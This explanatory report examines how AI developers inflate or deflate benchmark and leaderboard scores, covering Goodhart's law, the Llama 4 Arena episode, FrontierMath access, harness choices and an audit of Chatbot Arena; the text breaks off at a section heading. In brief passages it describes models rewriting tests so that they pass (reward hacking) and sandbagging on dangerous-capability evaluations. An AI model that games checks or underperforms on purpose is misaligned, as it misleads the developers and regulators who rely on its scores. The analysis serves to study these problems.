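# How AI developers game benchmarks and leaderboards, and what this means for regulation by evaluation score

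## Scores, targets and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and lawmakers have begun to write them into the rules that decide which models need extra safeguards. Some developers have raised their scores without equally improving the model that the public gets. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a statistical relation between a measure and what it stands for tends to break down once people act on the measure to control outcomes.

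### How a model gets a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides a benchmark into a test dataset, a task and a metric. The test dataset is a collection of items separate from the model's training data, and each item usually pairs an input with the desired output. The task is the kind of problem the items represent. The metric is the scoring rule that turns the model's outputs into a number.

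*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes SWE-bench, a programming benchmark with 2,294 items. Each item is a real problem that someone reported in an open-source Python project. The model receives the project's code and the report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The benchmark then runs the project's own automatic tests. Under its scoring rule, an item counts as solved if the tests pass, and the score is the percentage of items solved.

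A test harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run a model on a benchmark. It determines whether the model can run code before answering, how long it can work and how many attempts count. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same benchmark, and two published scores are directly comparable only when the harnesses match.

Some leaderboards list benchmark results, but Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for the better one. The site computes each model's Arena score from many such votes, on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means that voters should prefer the leading model in about 64 of 100 decided comparisons. The designers wanted to avoid a weakness of fixed benchmarks, whose items can leak into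 training data, so Arena has no fixed items or answer key. But an Arena score depends on who votes, what they ask and which rivals the model is compared with, and developers can still learn what voters like.

### Why developers care about the number

A company that wants to buy access to a model can try two or three on its own work, and will often use published scores to choose which ones to try. Journalists report which model leads, and investors can read a high rank as a sign that a laboratory is keeping up. It is hard to measure from outside how much weight buyers and investors give to scores, but easier to see what developers do. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as central to how companies release and market AI tools. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to obtain a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

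Regulators are the newest audience for benchmark scores. The European Union's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks in its provisions on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Providers of those models have additional duties.

All of these people use the score because the thing they care about is hard to observe directly. That difficulty also creates the temptation to game the score. If a developer can gain five points with less effort by preparing for the test than by building a better model, and the audience sees only the five points, the developer has an incentive to prepare for the test.

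### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The law takes its name from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. The Bank asked him to find out whether the amount of money people hold is predictably related to incomes and interest rates. In his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the relation looked quite stable in the results he published in 1970. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending its direct limits on bank lending, because a stable relation would let it limit money growth through interest rates alone. The new policy began in 1971, and within two years broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, had grown far faster than the relation predicted.

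Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of rules itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits, whereas critics blamed lax policy. Banks offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and immediately depositing it. Such transactions increase the money total but have little to do with spending. The relation for a narrower definition of money held up over the same period. Similar relations became unreliable in most developed countries, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the definition that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

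Goodhart made that observation at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, stating that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a blog, he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The original case fits the slogan only partly, because broad money still carried information after the relation that the Bank had relied on failed. A surge in broad money came before a surge in inflation, and a fall in broad money came before a fall in inflation, which convinced most British monetarists that it was the right indicator after all.

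Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had reached a similar idea. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) goes back to a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law concerns social indicators such as school test results or crime figures. He argued that the more weight decisions place on an indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

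The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing in *'Improving ratings'* about the growing national scrutiny of teaching, research and administration in British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes between students less and less well as everyone comes to expect it.

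The three statements make different predictions, though people often quote them as one law. Goodhart's is about a correlation, and it can hold without any dishonesty. The banks that competed for deposits were doing what the new rules encouraged. Applied to AI, it implies that benchmark scores will become less correlated with usefulness. Campbell also predicts that people will tamper with the indicator and that the activity it measures will suffer, as when engineers neglect whatever the tests leave out. He treats the damage as a matter of degree. Strathern's sentence does not, and read literally it is too strong, since a measure under pressure may lose a tenth of its value or all of it. Anyone deciding whether to write a score into law needs to know how much of its value the score would lose.

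Goodhart also remarks in his encyclopedia entry that authorities often want to show that they have met a target they set. They may therefore hold back when they notice that the regulated party is manipulating the result.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish the different mechanisms that the slogan covers. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who admits every case in which M reaches a threshold c. The same description applies to anyone who selects by a score, including a buyer with a shortlist.

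In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky error. Suppose that the true skill of models averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, that a benchmark adds random error of the same size, and that both are normally distributed. A model that scores 64 then has an expected skill of 57, so on average half of its lead is luck. Every imperfect measure has this problem. The harm is mild here because a higher score still points to a better model, but it depends on the shape of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same setup, M = G + error, and finds only a weak effect for normally distributed errors. If very large errors are rare but much more common than very large differences in the goal (that is, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the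 goal's), the relation can reverse, so that among the top scores a higher M goes with a lower G. Something similar would happen on a leaderboard where a few mediocre models had seen all the answers, since those models would fill the top places.

The *extremal* variant appears when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, on a programming benchmark with some faulty tests, a higher score means better programming lower down the scale, but near the ceiling it may mean that a model has reproduced whatever those tests require. Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The auditors found material flaws in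 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

*Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on a proxy that does not itself drive the goal. The two may move together because a third factor drives both, in which case raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against an automatic judge of quality, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a judge may learn to favour length, and training against that judge then yields longer answers of the same quality. In Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example, a teacher alters the grades, which changes the measure without teaching the pupils anything. They also describe a teacher who drills general test-taking skills, which may raise scores on two tests but make one a worse predictor of the other.

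The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own goals. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the reward changes the other party's goal to its old goal plus the regulator's metric. That party then looks for the easiest way to raise the metric, including through causes the regulator had never considered because nobody had tried to change them before. A legal threshold on a test score would change a developer's goals in the same way.

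The variants overlap because an adversary can exploit any of the others, for instance by entering many versions of a model until random error gives one of them a high score. A regulator can correct for random error with more test items and statistical methods, but an adversary responds to the correction.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising or lowering a score by more than the change in the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose a model's score on a programming benchmark rises from 60 to 75. If its score on newly written items of the same kind and difficulty has also risen by about 15 points, the developer has improved the model. If the score on the new items has risen by only 3 points, most of the gain is limited to the original benchmark items.

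By this definition, a developer who worked on programming only because a benchmark rewarded it has not gamed the benchmark if the model became better at programming. One may still share Campbell's worry about what the developer neglected meanwhile.

The definition does not require intent either. A team that tries fifty training recipes and keeps the one with the best benchmark result is selecting partly for luck, even if every member is scrupulous. The result is overfitting, which means that the model suits the particular items of the test and part of its success does not carry over to new ones. Deliberate gaming produces the same gap between test scores and performance on new items, for example when staff add test items to the training data, or when they submit to a leaderboard a variant (one of several versions of a model that a developer could release) that they have tuned to please voters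 and do not intend to release. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart. The distinction matters for blame and penalties, but much less to someone who relied on the score.

A model can also cheat on its own. Given a programming task and access to the files, it might rewrite the tests so that they pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) defines it as an AI agent's use of gaps in its evaluation to score high without doing what its designers wanted. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside active manipulation by the model because the models in its experiments were too weak for it. Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as persistent across model generations and argue that it is structural, because an evaluation covers only some of the dimensions of quality and a model optimised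 against it will put too little effort into the rest. They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that beyond some level of capability a model would go from exploiting an evaluation to degrading it.

Here the false score may mislead the developer itself, since its engineers use the test to guide their work. But if the developer notices the cheating and publishes the score anyway, it is gaming the test too.

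### Two directions

Developers have reason to inflate their scores on commercial leaderboards, where high scores are rewarded. Some rules create the opposite incentive. If a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, brings extra duties or delays a release, the developer benefits from a low one. Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging, and Eriksson and colleagues cite work which found that developers can program models to do it.

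Deflating a score may be easier than inflating one. To inflate a score, a developer has to get the model to produce more right answers. To deflate one, it can be enough to put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance in a test, by leaving out useful tools or stopping after one attempt. The developer can then report the score truthfully, although the test was weak. Customers can also expose an inflated score, because they use the model and may be disappointed. If a model is more dangerous than its score suggested, that might not become apparent until someone misuses it.

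In the best-known case of gaming, Meta entered a specially tuned Llama 4 variant on Chatbot Arena in 2025, inflating its score for commercial advantage. The lessons of that case don't all apply to regulation. Unlike a voting website, a regulator can demand access, send in an external evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its tests) and punish a false report. The stakes for the firm are also higher under regulation, and it may profit from a lower score instead of a higher one.

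So it is an open question whether firms will game evaluation scores in the same way when regulators rely on them. Case reports and an audit of Chatbot Arena are evidence of what developers have done when only reputation and sales were at stake, and contamination studies help estimate how large the resulting errors are. Legal texts show how much depends on a score, and in which direction. Experiments can show whether a safety score can change while the danger stays the same. The closest thing to a direct test comes from industries such as car making, where official tests have had legal force for decades. Formal models help work out which features of those cases should carry over to AI.

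## Documented cases of developers presenting flattering scores

The Llama 4 case is the best documented of these disputes, because anyone could download the model Meta released and the leaderboard's operator published the votes. In other cases outsiders had less evidence, and what they can conclude depends largely on what the developer disclosed. A developer can omit a fact that changes what a score means, put it in small print, or state it openly but still show the score beside others that aren't comparable.

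### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, in early April 2025. In the announcement, which the programmer Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena was Chatbot Arena's name at the time, and "ELO" is its chess-style rating. The score put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

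Users then found that the Maverick variant on the leaderboard was not the one they could download, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 head-to-head contests for public review. The Decoder reported that the experimental variant's answers in these contests were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Such features can win votes without making an answer more accurate.

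LMArena wrote on 8 April that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the variant to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not accuse Meta of breaking a rule. LMArena promised to change its rules and to add the released version of Maverick. Once added, that version ranked far lower, behind several older models including GPT-4o, which the experimental variant had outranked.

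Because the leaderboard and the voting procedure were the same for both variants, the fall in rank mostly reflects the difference between the model Meta advertised and the model it released.

Meta replied that it had been experimenting with variants, and described the one on the leaderboard as optimised for conversation. In Meta's defence, the word "experimental" appeared in both the launch post and the variant's name on Arena. A careful reader could learn that a special version had earned the 1417, but not that Meta had tuned it to please the kind of people who vote on Arena. Researchers who later audited the leaderboard counted 27 variants that Meta had privately tested there before the launch.

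A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test sets of ordinary benchmarks. Al-Dahle called this "simply not true", as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported. Arena votes can't show whether it happened, because Arena has no answer key for a developer to train on. At least one testing error lowered Meta's scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout's score on its combined index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder.

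In an interview with the *Financial Times* in early 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" (quoted in Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation*). He said the team had improved its scores by running different models on different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta itself had later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to boost its scores in particular areas.

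LeCun's account covers more than Arena. If one variant scores 80 on programming and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 and 80, a table that takes the better score for each task shows 80 and 80, which neither variant achieved. If Meta published such a table without explanation, that part of the case belongs under undisclosed. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was also leaving to found his own company and, according to The Decoder, spoke harshly about Meta's AI division in general. He names no benchmarks in the quoted remarks, which concern the choice of variants and so neither confirm nor contradict Al-Dahle's denial about test sets.

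### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not even to email about them, so many people assumed that no AI developer could see the material. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark.

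On the same day, a new version of the benchmark's paper added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described this change and included a second-hand claim that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

Epoch AI confirmed most of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI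 company was paying, but many of them did not know. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the forum post and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

Critics called the affair "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The funding, ownership and access are all established, and OpenAI had an advantage over rivals who had never seen the problems. However, nobody in the exchange showed that OpenAI had used that advantage.

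Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the FrontierMath material. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing gives this denial some support, since Epoch began collecting problems only around September and OpenAI announced o3 in December. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, also believed o3's score was legitimate.

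Several commenters on the forum post pointed out that a developer can keep a promise not to train on the problems and still overfit to the benchmark, by running successive versions of a model on it and keeping whatever raises the score. According to The Decoder, Glazer acknowledged that Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the unseen problems.

Even that test would have been imprecise. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a score of 20% or 30%. The test could reveal a score that depended largely on inside knowledge, but it could easily miss one inflated by five points.

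The access was not disclosed until about a month after OpenAI had used the score to promote o3. Whether the access inflated the score is unknown.

### How far the settings move a score

A developer can also make its model compare better without a special variant or any knowledge of the test, because most benchmarks leave many settings unspecified. Epoch AI compared results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified under different scaffolds. A scaffold is the part of the harness that instructs the model, gives it tools and runs it step by step. Changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a separate review of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI concluded that performance depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's own ability. Two developers can therefore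 accurately report scores ten points apart for equally good models.

The effect is smaller on simpler tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond generally matched those from independent runs. This suggests that developers' figures are fairly reliable where the settings leave little room for choice.

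The interface a tester uses to connect to a model also affects the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use.

Developers sometimes leave out part of a benchmark. OpenAI tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI attributes to difficulties with the testing infrastructure. A model that solved 70% of the 477 problems would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. That distortion is small for a buyer, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

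The right harness depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Epoch recommends a common scaffold for comparing models, and the best commercial products for finding the limit of what a model can do. A developer that adapts the harness to its own model may be measuring that limit or tuning to the benchmark.

### Two scores on one day

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and claimed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model that day. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history instead of losing it. ARC Prize ran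 both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

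OpenAI had defended the adapter's approach five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were puzzled that their previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at the games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. So the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that its products run with these settings, so a test without them understates what customers get.

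The argument is a good one for Astra's own score, but it does not justify the comparison OpenAI drew. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI knew from its July experiment that the same two settings had nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, so it had reason to expect that 7.8% was too low for this comparison.

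TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched figures without the caveat. Its journalists, who cover these scores professionally, had either missed the footnote or not seen why it mattered.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW noted that it uses documented features that any developer can call. TNW's account is more persuasive, because rivals can build an equivalent for their own models. The chip maker Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, so the 30.2% in OpenAI's table was not the highest score that model could reach, just as 62.7% was not the highest for Astra.

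The two scores are not comparable, and ARC Prize's report openly labelled both and explained what each one measures. OpenAI disclosed the same fact in small print.

### Attempts, safeguards and omissions

The number of attempts allowed can change a score as much as the harness can. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was fair because OpenAI gave both counts for both models and put the single-attempt scores in its table. If it had compared Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score, Astra's lead would have been 43 points instead of 32.

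Readers can't calculate a model's single-attempt score from its four-attempt score alone, or the reverse. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving every task and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Sol, with *p* = 0.559 and *k* = 4, this gives 96%, but OpenAI observed 68.7%. The observed score is probably lower because Sol solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

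OpenAI made a milder version of the same choice throughout its table, where each score is the best from any level of reasoning effort, as a statement below the table explains. On ARC-AGI-3, the six adapter results average 98.3%, so reporting the best instead of the average added about 1.6 points. The top score came at the third-highest level of effort, which suggests that part of the margin was luck.

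OpenAI advertised a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran the test without the safeguards it applies in production, and the version it released refuses the more advanced tasks of this kind. The score can therefore mislead customers, who, as with Maverick, don't get the performance it measured. But OpenAI explained the difference in the main text, and a regulator who wants to know how dangerous the underlying model could be needs a measurement made without safeguards.

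Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a Tech Trenches commentary on the launch, noted that OpenAI had left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, although its president had used the launch to welcome the era of artificial general intelligence. Few developers list the tests they decided not to report, so such omissions usually go undisclosed. The omission is weak evidence of concealment, because OpenAI might have considered GDPval outdated and it did publish some unfavourable results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

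### Scores that changed after publication

Some of the figures in OpenAI's launch post changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up on an internal test, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by early evening, and 4.2% again the next day. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while the score listed for its main rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. The drop to 78% doubled Astra's published lead for a few hours.

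A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists in advance gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published score was 99.9%. The first figure matches ARC Prize's result for maximum effort in the adapter, and the second is its result for high effort. OpenAI may simply have replaced one run with a better one.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. She reported that the company had made corrections so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate for the models that people can use. Variation of a few points does not explain a drop of almost ten points in a competitor's score. However, some changes hurt Astra's relative position. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a newer set of software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made the new model's lead look smaller, and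 TNW found that two of Anthropic's scores on a medical benchmark had gone up. OpenAI also reversed several of the edits within a day, which is at least as consistent with haste as with a plan to mislead.

TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are still changing. He proposed that companies state what they changed whenever they revise a published figure. Because OpenAI had not done so, the revisions count as undisclosed, whatever caused them.

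The complaint extended beyond OpenAI. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the programming scores that several developers had published that week. By those scores, Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie did not believe the ranking, because the developers had released too little about their harnesses, prompts and tools for anyone to compare the numbers.

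In November, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of audits, checks for leaked test items and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the benchmark. The paper's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and stopped using in February 2026 because it was contaminated (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). An audit trail would also have exposed the mismatched harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, but it would have revealed who owned the FrontierMath problems only if it covered funding and access.

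### What case reports can show

In these cases, large developers presented scores in ways that made their models look better than a fair comparison would. Only the Maverick case includes a direct test of the advertised variant against the released one.

These cases don't show how common the practice is. Each came to light because outsiders had something to compare: a downloadable model, successive versions of a paper, a second run by the benchmark's owner, or archived copies of a web page. A developer that tests a closed model internally and publishes one number gives outsiders much less to check, so the known cases probably undercount the real ones. But honest reporting rarely makes news, so these cases also don't show how many scores were sound.

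Case reports are also poor evidence of intent. The company with undisclosed access to FrontierMath may never have used the problems, and a rushed launch could explain the changing Astra figures. LeCun's remark that the team chose models "to give better results" is the only insider statement about motive, and he made it months after the event, when he was leaving his job. To estimate how often developers select their scores and how much they gain by it, researchers need records of many submissions by many companies to the same leaderboard.

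## Private testing on Chatbot Arena: an audit and the reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined data on about 2 million head-to-head contests, which the site calls battles, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They concluded that a few large companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. LMArena, the site's operator, rejected most of their conclusions.

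Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, or at its research lab. The others came from universities and institutes, including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The authors disclose the Cohere connection and explain that the study grew out of a complaint. In late 2024 Cohere noticed that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than proprietary models. It asked why, and learned in the discussions that some companies were privately testing several variants. Cohere's interest in the outcome is a reason to check the paper's inferences, and most of them can be checked with simple arithmetic.

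### From votes to a score

Besides picking the better answer, an Arena visitor can vote for a tie or for "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site chooses which models meet. A simple average of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives every model a score *R* and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

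P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Suppose A has 1300 points and B has 1250. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10^−0.125 is 0.75. A should therefore win 1/1.75 of the decided votes, or 57%. Arena's software works backwards from the votes to find the scores that make the observed results most probable.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Arena's scores are no longer strictly Elo scores. Elo gives recent games more weight, while Arena now counts every vote equally because it assumes that a model does not change. Arena keeps only Elo's scale.

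The formula also lets Arena compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C in 76% of decided votes. Real votes fit the formula only roughly. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that contests between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

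Random error matters more for private testing. In a close contest, the standard error of a score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, according to a derivation in Singh and colleagues' appendix. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires to list a model, and 6 points after 3,000.

### Counting hidden variants

Arena removed private tests from the data it published, so Singh and colleagues had to look for them on the live site. Between January and March 2025 they used a script to collect 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and ask the competing models "Who are you?" Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the question also kept the script from affecting the ranking. As a further precaution, they had the script ask something both models would get right, such as the capital of England, and vote for a tie.

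Many of the answers came from models with code names such as "kronus" and "goblin". The researchers attributed 27 of these to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on Arena's leaderboard for tasks with images. The makers of 14 anonymous models remained unknown.

A model's description of itself is imperfect evidence of who made it. The researchers had more than 20 answers naming Meta or its Llama models from each of 14 of Meta's 27 variants, but for two others they had only a single answer. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass questions on to other companies' models, produced answers identifying them as ChatGPT, so the researchers used their code names to reassign them. A few such mistakes would not change the overall finding, and LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply.

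The count depends on the period. Meta was about to launch Llama 4, so its number was probably unusually high, and the researchers think they undercounted companies that had fewer launches in those months. They see an earlier sign of parallel testing in November 2024, when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. Google could not have developed the second model in a day, but it might have finished two versions a week apart rather than tested them in parallel.

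Singh and colleagues call the practice an unstated policy that favours preferred companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like OpenAI and xAI.

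This largely answers the charge that Arena refused requests from smaller companies. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear. A university lab that had read only the published rules could reasonably have submitted one model and waited for its score.

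### Prompts, exposure and retirement

Every battle also gives the developer a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives. If a third party hosts the model, the developer could ask Arena for only 20% of the data.

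LMArena objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about whether open-weight models such as Llama count as open. If they do, Singh and colleagues' separate figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's.

The amount of data a company collects also depends on how often Arena selects its models for battles. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in about 34% of the battles that the script collected, whereas the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. These are rough estimates from 100 to 152 battles a day. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible reason, but the practice gives the leading companies the most data, which they can use to stay ahead.

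The researchers also report that Arena silently retired 205 of the 243 models by reducing their battles to almost none, while its official list of retired models named only 47. The paper's breakdown by licence suggests that the 205 include most of those 47. Even if they include all 47, Arena retired 158 models without listing them.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because visitors' questions change over time. In April 2023 more than 80% of prompts were in English, and by January 2025 just over half were. A model that left the site early keeps a score based on the earlier mix of questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and shifted the contests from one kind to the other. When they removed one model halfway through, the final order of the four changed. The simulation shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how large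 the effect is on the real leaderboard.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

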